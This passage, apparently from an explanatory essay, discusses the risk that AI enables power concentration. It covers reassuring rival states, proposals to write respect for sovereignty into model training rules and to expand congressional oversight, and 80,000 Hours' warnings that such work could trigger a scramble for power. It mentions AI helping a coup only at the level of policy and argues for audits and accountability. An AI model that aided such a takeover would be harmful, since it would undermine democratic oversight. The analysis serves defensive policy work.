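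Uncertainty makes reassurance easier. A rival can't be sure that AI will make decisive superiority possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would then attack. If the rival puts each chance at 50 percent, it would estimate a 12.5 percent risk of being overwhelmed. Measures that halved the chance of an attack would lower that estimate to about 6 percent, which could prevent a war if the rival would start one only when the risk was above 10 percent.

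Patell and Guest propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that developers train models to follow. They would also give Congress more say over first strikes and covert operations, and more information about secret weapons programmes. These measures would also make the president more accountable at home. During the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory, but at the time it faced a rival that could retaliate. New limits on AI weapons could also alarm other countries by suggesting that such weapons were coming.

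### How the effort could backfire

80,000 Hours warns that work against power concentration could start a scramble for power. If people believe everyone else is trying to take control, some will try to do it first. Detailed accounts of how a small group could seize power might also give somebody the idea. People who stand to gain from concentrated power may organise against reforms once they hear of them.

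The Cold War included one such scramble, though 80,000 Hours gives no example. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when it was actually behind. Their fear helped justify a large American build-up, and the Soviet Union then built more missiles too.

The suggested precautions are fairly modest. People who lack good judgement about such risks, and have nobody to correct them, should work on something else. Those who do the work should use less hostile language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". They should also favour measures such as transparency rules and audits, which would be of little use to someone seeking power, over detailed studies of how a takeover might happen. 80,000 Hours thinks that, for now, most people should keep the problem in mind but not work on it directly.

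Too much caution would also do harm, because legislators who have never heard how AI could help a coup are unlikely to pass laws against it. A researcher can explain why an army's AI should be accountable to the courts without publishing a plan for taking over the army.
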